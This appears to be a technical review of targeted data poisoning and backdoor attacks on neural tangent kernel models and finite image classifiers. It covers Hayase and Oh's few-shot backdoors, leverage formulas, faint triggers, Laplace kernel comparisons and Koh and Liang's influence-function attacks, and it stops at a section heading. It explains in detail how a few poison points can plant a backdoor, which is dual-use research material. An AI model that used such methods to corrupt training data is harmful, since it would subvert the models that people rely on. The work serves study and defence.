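# Targeted data poisoning of neural tangent kernel models and of finite neural networks

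## Kernel regression, the neural tangent kernel and data poisoning

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds or alters training examples so that a machine-learning model trained on them behaves as the attacker wishes. Hayase and Oh (2022), in *Few-shot Backdoor Attacks via Neural Tangent Kernels*, point out that developers often scrape training data from public sources with little quality control, or pool it from many contributors, which gives an attacker a chance to tamper with it. For a neural network, it is hard to work out by theory how much of the data the attacker must control, because nobody can write down a trained network's predictions without training it.

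Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that as a network's layers grow wider without bound, training by gradient descent becomes kernel regression, an older and simpler method whose predictions follow from a closed formula. This formula gives the exact effect of a poisoned example. However, real networks have finite width, and many learn in ways that the formula leaves out, so a calculation for the kernel may overstate or understate the danger to the network.

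### Kernel regression

A kernel is a function $K(x,x')$ that takes two inputs and returns a number measuring how similar they are. Kernel regression predicts the label of a new input by weighting the training labels according to these similarities. Write $X$ for the $n$ training inputs, $y$ for the column of their labels, $K(X,X)$ for the $n \times n$ matrix of similarities among the training inputs, and $K(x,X)$ for the row of similarities between a new input $x$ and each training input. The prediction is

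$$f(x) = K(x,X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}\,y .$$

Two training points are enough to see what the formula does. Let each have similarity 1 to itself, let their labels be $+1$ and $-1$, and let a new input have similarity 0.8 to the first and 0.4 to the second. If the training points have nothing in common, so that $K(x_1,x_2)=0$, the inverse matrix changes nothing. The weights on the labels are 0.8 and 0.4, and the prediction is $0.8-0.4=0.4$. Now suppose that the training points resemble each other, with $K(x_1,x_2)=0.5$. The weights become

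$$\frac{0.8-0.5\times 0.4}{1-0.5^2}=0.8 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.4-0.5\times 0.8}{1-0.5^2}=0 ,$$

and the prediction rises to 0.8. The second label has dropped out altogether. The new input resembles $x_2$ only as much as its resemblance to $x_1$ would lead one to expect, so $x_2$ adds nothing of its own. The inverse matrix makes this correction across all the training points at once. *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation*, an introduction written for AI alignment researchers, describes a kernel method as taking a weighted average of the labels of nearby points. That is a fair first picture, though the weights need not add up to one and can be negative: had the new input's similarity to $x_2$ been 0.2, the weight on the second label would have been about $-0.27$.

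Without further terms the model reproduces every training label exactly. A ridge term, a penalty on the size of the fitted function, relaxes this:

$$f(x) = K(x,X)\,\big(K(X,X)+\lambda I\big)^{-1}\,y , \qquad \lambda>0 ,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. With $\lambda=0.5$ the weights in the second example become 0.5 and 0.1, and the prediction falls from 0.8 to 0.4. The model also stops short of its own training labels, predicting 0.5 instead of 1 at $x_1$. The ridge matters for poisoning because it limits how far the model will bend to accommodate a single label.

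Kernel regression can also be described as linear regression on a fixed set of features, and the neural tangent kernel depends on this description. A kernel can be written as an inner product, $K(x,x')=\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x')$, where $\phi(x)$ is a list of numerical features of $x$. Training sets the weight on each feature, but the features don't depend on the training data.

### From a network to a kernel

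A neural network computes an output $f(x;\theta)$ from an input $x$ and a long list of adjustable parameters $\theta$. Training starts from random values $\theta_0$. Close to that starting point, a first-order Taylor expansion approximates the output:

$$f(x;\theta)\approx f(x;\theta_0)+\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

The right-hand side is the linearised network. It is linear in the parameters but not, in general, in the input, as Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, stress. In other words it is a linear regression, shifted by the initial output, in which the features of $x$ are the entries of the gradient $\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)$, one for each parameter. The kernel that belongs to these features is the neural tangent kernel (NTK):

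$$\Theta(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta_0).$$

Two inputs are similar in this sense when a change of parameters that raises the output on one also raises it on the other.

Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, set out what happens when gradient descent trains such a model. Under squared loss, half the sum of $(f(x_i)-y_i)^2$, a small step of size $\eta$ changes the parameters by $-\eta\sum_i \nabla_\theta f(x_i)\,(f(x_i)-y_i)$. Taking the inner product with the gradient at any input $x$ gives the effect on the output there:

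$$\Delta f(x) = -\eta\sum_i \Theta(x,x_i)\,\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big).$$

Each training point thus pushes the output at $x$ by its own remaining error, multiplied by its similarity to $x$. This much holds for a real network too, to first order in the step size, except that its gradients, and with them $\Theta$, change as training goes on. In the linearised network they stay fixed. The errors on the training set therefore shrink exponentially, as $e^{-\eta\Theta t}$ with $\Theta=\Theta(X,X)$, and if that matrix is invertible they vanish in the end. Adding up all the pushes from start to finish gives

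$$f_\infty(x)=\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}y+\Big[f_0(x)-\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}f_0(X)\Big].$$

The first term is the kernel regression formula without ridge, with the NTK as its kernel. The bracket comes from the network's random initial output $f_0$ and disappears if that output is zero. Chizat and colleagues make it zero in their experiments either by subtracting the initial output or by pairing every neuron with a copy of opposite sign.

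This result requires squared loss. Under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, some outputs keep growing throughout training, and Lee and colleagues found that the linearised network could then differ greatly from the original late in training. Stopping early also changes the result. Jacot and colleagues show that training fits the directions with the largest kernel eigenvalues first, so a short run leaves the weaker directions mostly unfitted, similar to the effect of a ridge penalty.

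So far the argument concerns only the linearised network. Width is what brings a real network close to it. Consider one hidden layer of $n$ neurons,

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}a_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x),$$

where $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function and the weights $a_j$ and $w_j$ start at random values whose size does not depend on $n$. Because of the factor in front, the gradient with respect to any one neuron's weights has a size of about $1/\sqrt n$, and gradient descent moves those weights by about that much. The move then alters the output by about $1/\sqrt n \times 1/\sqrt n = 1/n$. But $n$ neurons push in the same direction, so the total change in the output does not shrink with width, and the network can fit its labels while each neuron hardly moves.

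The NTK of this network is an average over its $n$ neurons. At initialisation, the average approaches a fixed value as $n$ grows, by the law of large numbers. It barely changes during training because its terms barely change. Jacot and colleagues proved both results for networks of any depth, taking the layer widths to infinity one after another. Lee and colleagues let all the widths grow together and proved that, for a learning rate below a certain threshold, both the gap between the network and its linearisation and the change in the kernel during training shrink at least as fast as $1/\sqrt n$. In their experiments with small networks on handwritten digits, the change in the kernel shrank faster, at closer to $1/n$. These limits assume a training set of fixed size. Lee and colleagues observed that the gap grows with the amount of data, so a width that is large enough for a few hundred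 examples may be too small for fifty thousand.

The name "NTK" covers three different kernels, and later results depend on which one a study uses. The infinite-width NTK is the limit just described. It depends on the network's depth, its nonlinearity and the variance of its initial weights, but not on the particular weights drawn. The empirical NTK at initialisation is computed from the gradients of one network before training, so it does depend on that network's random weights. Its distance from the infinite-width kernel shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, more slowly than the kernel's movement shrank in those digit experiments. Lee and colleagues found that the empirical kernel predicts the training of a finite network better than the infinite-width kernel does, and they attribute this to the difference in rates.

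The empirical NTK after training uses the gradients at the trained weights. Unlike the other two kernels, it reflects any change that training has made to the network's internal representation. The theorems about wide networks do not justify treating it as fixed while the network is trained from scratch on other data, so its use is an approximation that has to be tested in experiments. Hayase and Oh use the kernel from the end of a training run on clean data, and they report that poisons designed on either of the other kernels worked far less well on the network itself.

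### The kernel regime and feature learning

A neural network is in the kernel regime, which Chizat and colleagues call lazy training, when its NTK barely changes during training. The opposite is feature learning, in which the internal representation, and so the NTK, adapts to the data. For example, an image classifier learns features when it develops neurons that respond to dogs' noses while learning to recognise dogs. A kernel model can only reweight the features it had at the start.

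It would be natural to conclude that wide networks are lazy and narrow ones learn features. Chizat and colleagues showed that the deciding factor is scale. They ask when the loss can fall a long way before the network's gradients change appreciably, and for squared loss they arrive at the condition

$$\kappa=\|f_0-y\|\,\frac{\|D^2f_0\|}{\|Df_0\|^2}\ll 1 ,$$

where $\|f_0-y\|$ is the distance from the initial outputs to the labels, $Df_0$ the first derivative of the outputs with respect to the parameters and $D^2f_0$ the second. Multiply the network's output by a constant $\alpha$. The second derivative grows by $\alpha$ and the square of the first by $\alpha^2$, so $\kappa$ falls as $1/\alpha$ provided that the initial output stays bounded. The reason is simple: if the output is a thousand times more sensitive to the parameters, they need to move only about a thousandth as far to reach the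 labels, and over so short a distance almost any smooth function looks straight. Essentially any parametric model becomes lazy this way, whatever its width.

Whether a very wide network becomes lazy depends on how its output is normalised. For a two-layer network of $m$ neurons with a factor $\alpha(m)$ in front of the sum, Chizat and colleagues bound the expected $\kappa$ by a quantity of order $m^{-1/2}+(m\,\alpha(m))^{-1}$. With $\alpha(m)=1/\sqrt m$, the choice in the derivation above, both terms vanish as $m$ grows and the network becomes lazy. With $\alpha(m)=1/m$, the second term stays at 1 and the neurons keep moving however many there are. Chizat and colleagues also trained a widened VGG-11, a standard image-recognition network, on the CIFAR-10 image set, and it reached 89.7% test accuracy with ordinary training but 61.7% in the lazy regime.

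*The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes* (Karkada, 2024) places the two regimes on one scale, defined by an exponent $r$. In a training step, the hidden representation of an input changes by an amount of order $n^r$, where $n$ is the width. Stable training that uses every layer requires $r$ to lie between 0 and 1/2. At $r=0$ the network follows the NTK. At $r=1/2$, known as the maximal update parameterisation or μP, the representation changes by an amount comparable to its own size. The curvature that linearisation ignores is of order $n^{2r}/n$, so in the limit of infinite width it vanishes for every $r$ below 1/2. At finite width, the network's behaviour changes smoothly between the two regimes, so laziness is a matter of degree. *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength* (2024) also treats the amount of feature learning as an adjustable quantity, which under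 μP does not depend on width.

Karkada finds that standard parameterisation, the default initialisation in common software, does not lie anywhere on the scale and that very wide networks diverge under it. Lee and colleagues, however, extend their linearisation result to it. The two claims are compatible because Karkada holds the learning rate constant as width grows, while Lee and colleagues in effect reduce it. Karkada suspects that standard networks behave more like μP networks than like kernels at the moderate widths and learning rates used in practice, but this is a conjecture based on their stability.

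The relative size of the weights in different layers also affects whether a network learns features or trains lazily. In two-layer linear networks, similar weight sizes in both layers favour feature learning and unequal sizes tend to produce lazy training, but *Get rich quick* (2024) shows that in nonlinear networks an imbalance can favour either. Readers therefore can't tell which regime a study's networks were in if it reports only their width. Comparisons across widths can also mislead, because, as Karkada notes, researchers who fix the output scale and vary the width unintentionally change how lazy the networks are.

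### Poisoning attacks

Availability attacks on training data aim to lower accuracy on all test data. Targeted poisoning aims to change the predictions on chosen test inputs, perhaps only a single photograph, while leaving other predictions intact so that the usual accuracy checks don't detect the attack. In a backdoor attack, the chosen inputs are all those that contain a set pattern, called the trigger. For example, Hayase and Oh study a classifier that separates trucks from deer, using a faint striped pattern as the trigger. A successful backdoor makes the classifier label striped trucks as deer while still classifying ordinary pictures correctly.

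Attacks also differ in how they label poison points, the training examples that the attacker adds or changes. An attack with altered labels might label a picture of a truck as a deer. In a clean-label attack, every poison point has the label that a human checker would give it, and the attacker manipulates only the input. This leaves the attacker less freedom, but the poison points pass an inspection that would catch mislabelled examples.

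The usual measure of a targeted attack is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of targeted test inputs that the trained model assigns to the attacker's class. For a backdoor, the targeted inputs are test inputs from other classes with the trigger added. The ASR is above zero even without poison, because a model trained on clean data also makes mistakes. In the truck-and-deer experiment, such a model assigned 5.5% of triggered images to the target class. The attacker's budget is given either as the number of poison points or as the poison fraction, their share of the training data.

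Finding the best poison points is a problem with two levels. At the outer level the attacker chooses the points to serve a goal, and at the inner level the victim trains a model on whatever data result:

$$\min_{D_p}\; L_{\text{attack}}\big(f(\,\cdot\,;\theta^*)\big)\qquad\text{where}\qquad \theta^*=\arg\min_\theta\, L_{\text{train}}\big(\theta;\,D\cup D_p\big).$$

Here $D$ is the clean data and $D_p$ the poison. $L_{\text{attack}}$ is low when the trained model makes the mistakes that the attacker wants and, if the attack is to stay hidden, remains accurate elsewhere. The difficult part is $\theta^*$, because every candidate for $D_p$ requires a new training run, and improving a candidate gradually requires calculating how a small change in one example would propagate through thousands of training steps. Hayase and Oh call this impractical because it takes a great deal of computation and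 the resulting gradients are too noisy to be useful.

Kernel regression removes the inner level, so the attacker no longer has to account for a training run. The trained predictions are $K(x,X)K(X,X)^{-1}y$, with the poison points included in $X$ and $y$, which makes the attacker's goal an explicit, differentiable function of those points. The outer problem can still have many local optima, and Hayase and Oh found that their solutions always stayed close to the starting point. The formula is equally useful for analysis and defence, where it can be used to study how a single added point changes a prediction, or the most that a given number of added points could change it. Few models of comparable flexibility allow this, which is why so much of the theory of poisoning uses kernels. However, Hayase and Oh acknowledge that poisons designed for the kernel might not work on the network.

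The literature contains three views on how poisoning results for kernel models carry over to finite neural networks. Hayase and Oh represent the view that a few well-chosen points can control a kernel model and that neural networks share this weakness. A second view is that finite networks are harder to steer than models with fixed features. A third is that feature learning makes networks easier to backdoor than one would expect from a kernel model.

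## The view that a few points control kernel models and that networks inherit the weakness

Hayase and Oh (ICLR 2023) make the fullest case that a handful of examples can backdoor a neural network. Their evidence starts with kernel regression, using the empirical NTK of a trained image classifier as the kernel. When they added one poison point to about 8,000 pictures of trucks and deer, the kernel model classified 85.2% of unseen striped trucks as deer. Ten poison points raised the figure to 95.2%. They explain this sensitivity with a formula for the effect of one added example. They also compare the NTK with the older and much simpler Laplace kernel, and argue that the NTK is unusually vulnerable.

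### The effect of one added point

Let $f$ be the function that kernel regression without ridge fits to the clean data $X$ and $y$. The attacker adds one point $x_p$ with label $y_p$ in order to change the prediction at a target $x_a$. The size of the change depends on the residual kernel,

$$R(x,x')=K(x,x')-K(x,X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}K(X,x').$$

The term after the minus sign is the similarity that the clean data already account for, so $R$ measures the remaining similarity between the two inputs. If either input is a clean training point, $R$ is zero.

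Hayase and Oh obtain their formula by adding a row and a column to the kernel matrix and applying the Schur complement, a standard identity for inverting a matrix in blocks. There is also a shorter route. Try a new function of the form

$$f_{\text{new}}(x)=f(x)+c\,R(x,x_p).$$

Because $R(x,x_p)$ vanishes at every clean training point, this function still fits all the clean labels, whatever the constant $c$. It also fits the poison's label if $c=(y_p-f(x_p))/R(x_p,x_p)$. Like every kernel regression solution, it is a weighted sum of similarities to the training points, and if the enlarged kernel matrix is invertible, only one such sum fits every label. The new function is therefore the poisoned model, and the prediction at the target changes by

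$$f_{\text{new}}(x_a)-f(x_a)=\frac{R(x_a,x_p)}{R(x_p,x_p)}\,\big(y_p-f(x_p)\big).$$

The last factor is the gap between the poison's label and the clean model's prediction at the poison. The fraction is the poison's leverage on the target, or how far the prediction at the target moves for each unit that the prediction at the poison has to move. This explains why the label of $x_2$ dropped out of the prediction in the earlier two-point example. The new input had a similarity of 0.4 to $x_2$, but the first training point already accounted for all of it ($0.8\times0.5=0.4$). The residual similarity was therefore zero, and so was the leverage.

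$R(x,x')$ is the inner product of two feature vectors after removing every component in the span of the clean points' features. Suppose the only clean point has features $(1,0)$ and label $-1$, the poison has features $(1,e)$ and label $+1$, and the target has features $(1,0.4)$. Without ridge, kernel regression chooses the shortest weight vector that fits the data, which for the clean point alone is $(-1,0)$. The clean model therefore predicts $-1$ for both the poison and the target, and the gap between the poison's label and its prediction is 2. Removing the first coordinate leaves $e$ for the poison and 0.4 for the target, so the leverage is $0.4e/e^2=0.4/e$.

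| Poison's second feature $e$ | Leverage on the target | Poisoned prediction at the target | Second feature above which an input changes class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 1 | +1 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 2 | +3 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 4 | +7 | 0.05 |

When $e=0.4$, the poison coincides with the target, and the prediction there moves from $-1$ to the poison's label of $+1$. When $e=0.1$, it moves to $+7$. The clean point and the poison are now almost identical but have opposite labels, so the fitted function has to rise by 2 over a distance of 0.1. Because the function is linear in the features, it keeps rising at that rate until the target. The prediction at the clean point is still $-1$, so checking predictions on the clean training data would not detect the poisoning. If $e=0$, the two inputs are the same and no function can fit both labels.

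The steep slope comes from large weights. The poisoned weight vector is $(-1,5)$ for $e=0.4$ and $(-1,20)$ for $e=0.1$, and a ridge term would penalise the second far more heavily. The example also depends on having more features than clean points. If the clean points' features spanned the whole space, the residual kernel would be zero everywhere and the model would have no freedom left to fit the poison. The network that Hayase and Oh study has about ten million parameters and therefore as many gradient features, far more than the 8,000 images.

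### Why faint perturbations have more leverage

Hayase and Oh use the formula to explain an unexpected property of the poisons that their optimiser found. The optimiser started from training images with the full trigger, and it generally made the trigger fainter. To see why, write the poison as a clean image plus a small perturbation $\Delta_p$, and the target as another clean image plus the trigger $\Delta_a$. To first order, each perturbation shifts the features of its image by $D\phi\,\Delta$, where $D\phi$ is the derivative of the features with respect to the pixels. The features of the clean images themselves drop out of the residual kernel. Let $v_p$ and $v_a$ be the parts of the two shifts that lie outside the span of the clean features, and let $\alpha$ be the angle between them. The leverage is then

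$$\frac{v_p\cdot v_a}{\|v_p\|^2}=\frac{\|v_a\|}{\|v_p\|}\cos\alpha .$$

The perturbation of the poison appears once in the numerator and twice in the denominator, so halving it doubles the leverage. The gap does not shrink to compensate. Next to an image labelled $-1$, the clean model predicts about $-1$, and the gap to the poison's label stays close to 2. A target therefore changes class when the leverage exceeds one half, or

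$$\cos\alpha>\frac{\|v_p\|}{2\|v_a\|}.$$

The same trigger can shift the features of different images in different directions, so a backdoor has to work for shifts in many directions. If the poison contains the trigger at full strength and $v_p$ is as long as $v_a$, the poison captures only targets whose shift is within 60 degrees of its own. At a quarter of that strength, it captures targets within about 83 degrees. Beyond 90 degrees, the prediction moves the wrong way, and weakening the perturbation moves it further in that direction. When the attacker can add several poison points, each target needs only one whose shift has a similar direction, and the individual perturbations can be larger.

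Hayase and Oh's striped-trigger images fit this account. The perturbations followed the stripe pattern at reduced amplitude, and their average size grew with the number of poison points. The match was less clear when the trigger was a small checkered patch. The optimiser partly faded the patch on some images and left it unchanged on others, which Hayase and Oh attribute to local optima. The patch attack was also weaker, with ten points reaching an ASR of 79.8% on the kernel model. *A Proxy Attack-Free Strategy for Practically Improving the Poisoning Efficiency* (2023) likewise identifies two factors that make poison more efficient: the similarity between a clean image and its poisoned version, and the diversity of the poison points. The second corresponds to covering more directions. However, the paper's theoretical argument assumes that the network is a kernel regression, so it cannot show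 that the explanation applies to networks.

The derivation treats the target as a triggered copy of a training image. An unseen image has a residual component of its own, because the clean training data do not fully determine its features. A faint poison amplifies the effect of that component too, which can change the prediction even without the trigger. The steepest possible function may therefore damage accuracy on ordinary test images, so it is not the best backdoor. Hayase and Oh's objective penalised errors on such images.

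The poisoning objective also discouraged overshooting on triggered images. It measured squared error, so a prediction of $+7$, six units from the desired $+1$, was penalised more than an unchanged prediction of $-1$, which is only two units away. The objective therefore favoured strengthening a poison until most triggered images reached $+1$, but it didn't favour shrinking the perturbation indefinitely. This explains why the best perturbations are fainter than the trigger, but doesn't predict how faint they should be.

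### How the NTK differs from the Laplace kernel

Nothing in the one-point formula is particular to neural networks. To find out whether the NTK is more vulnerable than other kernels, Hayase and Oh compare it with the Laplace kernel,

$$K(x,x')=e^{-\|x-x'\|/\sigma},$$

in which similarity falls exponentially with distance at a rate set by the bandwidth $\sigma$. As $\sigma$ approaches zero, the model simply copies the label of the nearest training point. A single poison then affects only the inputs that are closer to it than to any clean point.

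The NTK does not decay in this way. The comparison uses the infinite-width NTK of a fully connected network with ReLU activations, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Geifman, Yaday and colleagues (2020), in *On the Similarity between the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels*, proved that for such networks without bias terms the kernel has the form

$$K(x,x')=\|x\|\,\|x'\|\,\hat K(u),\qquad u=\frac{x\cdot x'}{\|x\|\,\|x'\|},$$

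where $\hat K$ depends only on the angle between the inputs. Doubling the length of one input doubles the similarity. With a bias there is an additional term that depends only on the angle.

Moving sideways also increases the similarity eventually. For one hidden layer without bias, the recursion that Chen and Xu (2020), in *Deep Neural Tangent Kernel and Laplace Kernel Have the Same RKHS*, work with gives

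$$\hat K(u)=\frac{1}{\pi}\Big(2u\,(\pi-\arccos u)+\sqrt{1-u^2}\Big).$$

When an input starts at a unit vector and moves away from it at a right angle, the NTK similarity between the two rises from 2.0 to 4.2 at a distance of 10 and 32.8 at a distance of 100. It rises because the moving input keeps getting longer while the angle between the two approaches 90 degrees, where $\hat K$ is still positive. Under the Laplace kernel with $\sigma=6.33$, which Hayase and Oh chose to match their NTK at short distances, the similarity falls from 1 to 0.21 at a distance of 10 and about one ten-millionth at a distance of 100.

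Hayase and Oh built a three-dimensional data set to show what this means for an attack. The clean points lie on two parallel lines. At each whole number from $-100$ to $100$ along the first coordinate, one point has second coordinate $1$ and label $+1$, and another has second coordinate $-1$ and label $-1$. The third coordinate is zero for all the clean data, and the trigger adds $1$ to it. The attacker adds a single point labelled $+1$ at $(0,-1,\tilde z)$, just off the middle of the negative line, and wants the trigger to change the predicted class of every negative point.

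Under the NTK, the backdoor becomes stronger as $\tilde z$ approaches zero. With $\tilde z=10^{-6}$, the trigger flipped the predictions for all the points on the negative line. Under the Laplace kernel, the best choice was $\tilde z=1$, and the trigger flipped only one point. The model had merely memorised that point's training label, because the poison at $(0,-1,1)$ is identical to the triggered version of the clean point at $(0,-1,0)$. More than ten units along the line, the poison's influence was negligible. Without the trigger, the two models had similar decision boundaries, so their accuracy on clean data would not have revealed the difference in vulnerability.

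The different choices of $\tilde z$ may reflect the smoothness of the kernel, which Hayase and Oh do not separate from distance. Their small-perturbation argument requires a differentiable feature map, which the Laplace kernel does not have. If a clean point lies at zero on a line, with a poison at a distance $\delta$ from it and a target further along at a distance $d$, the one-point formula for the Laplace kernel gives a leverage of exactly $e^{-(d-\delta)/\sigma}$. The leverage is largest, at 1, when the poison is at the target, and it falls as the poison moves towards the clean point. Because the kernel has a kink at zero distance, the residual similarity of the poison with itself shrinks in proportion to $\delta$ instead of $\delta^2$, which is no faster than the numerator shrinks.

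The Gaussian kernel, $e^{-\|x-x'\|^2/2\ell^2}$, also decays with distance, but it has no kink. With $\ell=\sigma=1$, a target at distance 1 and a poison at distance 0.1, the leverage is about 6.4 under the Gaussian kernel and 0.41 under the Laplace kernel. If the target is at distance 5, the Gaussian leverage drops to about 0.0002. Smoothness at short range lets a poison gain leverage from a nearby clean point, and long-range behaviour determines how many targets the poison can reach. Comparing only the NTK and the Laplace kernel can't establish which of these two properties makes an attack succeed.

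Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, analyses a case in which the clean data play almost no role. A cluster of $m$ poison points, all near $\zeta$ and with label $y_t$, changes the prediction at a triggered input $x_0$ by

$$\Delta f(x_0)=y_t\,K(x_0,\zeta)\,\frac{m}{n\lambda+K(\zeta,\zeta)\,m},$$

where $n$ is the number of training points and $\lambda$ the ridge. Under the Gaussian kernel this can never exceed the label itself, however many copies the attacker adds. The poison is most effective when it is a "near-clone", by which Granziol means close to the triggered test input. Hayase and Oh's poisons gain their leverage by being close to clean data with the opposite label. The results do not conflict, because Granziol assumes that interactions between the poison and the clean data are negligible at the triggered input, and those interactions are the source of leverage above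 1.

Hayase and Oh also attacked the two kernels directly on the truck and deer images, starting the optimiser from random inputs. Under the NTK, one poison point made the attack succeed on every triggered image used in the optimisation, a training ASR of 100%. Under the Laplace kernel, ten points reached only 11%. Both models were 93% accurate on clean data. Hayase and Oh conclude that the Laplace kernel could not learn the poison without losing accuracy on clean data.

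The 11% is only a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve, because it depends on how well the optimiser worked. A random image is far from every photograph, so under the Laplace kernel it may have almost no influence on any prediction, which would leave the optimiser little to guide it. Hayase and Oh had found that their solutions stayed near the starting point. Starting from triggered photographs would have been a fairer test of the Laplace kernel. The kernels also differed in more than how they treat distance, since the attack's NTK came from a convolutional network that had already learned to separate trucks from deer.

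However, the NTK attack succeeded from a random start, so a poison does not have to begin near a clean image to control this kernel. Closeness to clean data is probably not the only source of leverage.

### Inputs of equal length

The NTK grows with distance only when inputs have different lengths. If every input has length 1, the data lie on a sphere, the factor $\|x\|\,\|x'\|$ is always 1, and the NTK depends only on the angle between inputs. Points on this sphere are at most 2 apart, so the Laplace kernel with $\sigma=6.33$ gives every pair a similarity of at least 0.73. It is therefore hardly local, and the contrast that the toy example depends on disappears.

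On the sphere, the Laplace kernel and the NTK of a fully connected ReLU network are closely related. Each kernel has a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), the set of functions it can represent at finite size, where size is the quantity that a ridge term penalises. Geifman and colleagues showed that both kernels decompose into the same basic patterns, the spherical harmonics. With one hidden layer, the weights of these patterns also fall at the same rate in both kernels as the patterns become finer, which makes the two spaces equal. For deeper networks, they proved only that the NTK's RKHS contains the Laplace kernel's. Chen and Xu proved the reverse inclusion, so the spaces are equal at every depth.

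Two kernels with the same function space can still make different predictions, because they can assign different norms to the same function and kernel regression without ridge picks the smallest-norm function that fits the data. Geifman and colleagues note that the weights of the patterns are not identical, even after correcting for shift and scale.

Equality implies that each kernel bounds the other up to a constant factor, and the same holds for the residual similarity of any input with itself. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the leverage of a poison is at most $\sqrt{R(x_a,x_a)/R(x_p,x_p)}$, so this bound can also differ between the kernels only by a constant factor. The theorems do not determine how large the constant is or how close an attack can get to the bound. They therefore allow a difference in vulnerability on the sphere, but they rule out the unlimited difference that appears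 when one kernel grows with distance and the other decays.

In practice, the Laplace kernel can match the NTK quite closely. *An Empirical Analysis of the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels* (2022) rescaled an NTK of depth 3 so that every input had similarity 1 to itself, then searched for the Laplace bandwidth that fitted it best. Without a bias, a Laplace kernel that matched the NTK for one pair of inputs was off by 0.098 for another. When the search also adjusted the bias, the error for the second pair fell to about 0.00002, while the error for the first rose only to about 0.0013. Geifman and colleagues compared the kernels on 90 small data sets, using a version of the Laplace kernel that also scales with the lengths of the inputs. Its average accuracy was 81.74%, against 81.95% for the NTK. But similar accuracy does not guarantee similar resistance to poison, because the one-point formula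 divides by a residual similarity that can be as small as the remaining difference between the kernels when a poison is close to clean data.

Chen and Xu's proof also bears on the small-perturbation argument. For nearly identical inputs on the sphere, the infinite-width ReLU kernel falls in proportion to the distance between them, so it has the same kink as the Laplace kernel. As a result, a poison's leverage on a fixed target levels off as the poison approaches a clean point, instead of growing without limit. The kernel has the same kink on Hayase and Oh's toy data, so the backdoor there approaches a finite strength as $\tilde z$ shrinks.

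The image experiments, however, used a network with GELU activations, a smooth relative of ReLU, because the method for optimising poisons needs a twice-differentiable network. The corresponding NTK has no kink, so the theorems about ReLU kernels do not cover it. With this kernel, the leverage that comes from faint perturbations would remain after the inputs are normalised. But this leverage would not be specific to neural networks, since the Gaussian kernel is also smooth.

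The network's learned features may also contribute to its vulnerability, but they can't fully explain it. Hayase and Oh report that poisons designed for the NTK of an untrained network, or for the infinite-width NTK, worked well on those kernels, neither of which contains anything learned from the images.

Real data usually do not lie on a sphere. Geifman and colleagues point out that the common practice is to standardise each input feature separately, which lets input lengths vary. Growth with distance may therefore contribute to the vulnerability of image models, but its contribution can't be estimated from the toy example, where some inputs are a hundred times longer than others. If those points were projected onto the sphere, the two classes would be only 0.02 apart at the ends of the lines, and the trigger would shrink to 0.01. Hayase and Oh attacked only the ordinary Laplace kernel.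 A better test would be to attack Geifman and colleagues' length-scaled Laplace kernel, which grows with input length but keeps the kink. Attacking the Gaussian kernel as well would help to separate the two effects.

### The step from the kernel to the network

Hayase and Oh's final step is a conjecture that under the NTK a training point's influence grows with its distance from the input, and that neural networks share this property. They say their plots of the two kernels confirm this, but the plots show only how the kernels behave. The inference to the network would be sound if the NTK stayed fixed while the network trained on the poisoned data. Theorems on wide networks guarantee this in the kernel regime, but the image classifier in the experiments was a finite network whose kernel had changed during training on clean data.

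Hayase and Oh therefore tested their poisons on the network too. Ten poison points designed on the kernel achieved an attack success rate of 72.1% on the trained network, but the single point that succeeded on 85.2% of triggered test images under the kernel succeeded on only 11.0% under the network.

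## The view that finite networks are harder to steer than fixed-feature models

Hayase and Oh's single poison point worked far less often on the network than on the kernel. This fits findings from 2017 and 2018, when researchers who attacked image classifiers found that a few poison points could control a model with fixed features, but that the same methods often failed when training could change the whole network.

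Many developers take a network that someone else has trained and retrain only its last layer on their own data. The frozen layers form a feature extractor, which turns each image into a fixed list of features, and the last layer computes a weighted sum of them, so the classifier is a kernel model. An attacker who knows the extractor can calculate any image's features in advance, and training on the poisoned data will not change them. Two images with the same features receive the same output, whatever weights the last layer learns. If the attacker makes a poison image whose features match those of the target image, a model that fits the poison's label must assign that label to the target too.

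This guarantee no longer holds when training updates every layer. The poison and the target still have different pixels, so gradient descent can adjust the earlier layers until the features of the two images differ. The network can then fit the poison's label and still classify the target correctly.

### Altering one training image

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, attacked a classifier of this frozen kind. An influence function estimates how a small change to one training example would affect a prediction, without retraining the model. For a change to the pixels $x$ of a training example $z$, the effect on the loss at a test image is proportional to

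$$-\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}})^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_x\nabla_\theta L(z),$$

where $L$ is the loss, $\theta$ the trained weights and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. The inverse of $H$ has a similar role to the residual kernel. It is large in directions along which the training data vary little, so an example that moves in such a direction has a strong effect on the model. Koh and Liang observed that their attacks did push training images in directions of low variance.

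They used Inception v3, an image-recognition network, and trained only its last layer on 900 pictures of dogs and 900 of fish. The classifier was right about 591 of 600 test images. For each of the 591, they tried to reverse the prediction by changing one training image too slightly for a person to notice, leaving its label unchanged. They succeeded for 335 images, or 57%. Changing two training images reversed 77% of the predictions, and changing ten reversed all but one. In another test, on 30 photographs of Koh's dog, altering one training image made the model misclassify 16.

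The attack moved an altered image's pixels by less than 1% of the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class, but it moved the image's features by about as much as the corresponding average distance in feature space. The extractor therefore amplified an almost invisible change. Koh and Liang expected the attack to become harder with more training examples, because there would be fewer directions of low variance.

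### The first attack on a whole convolutional network

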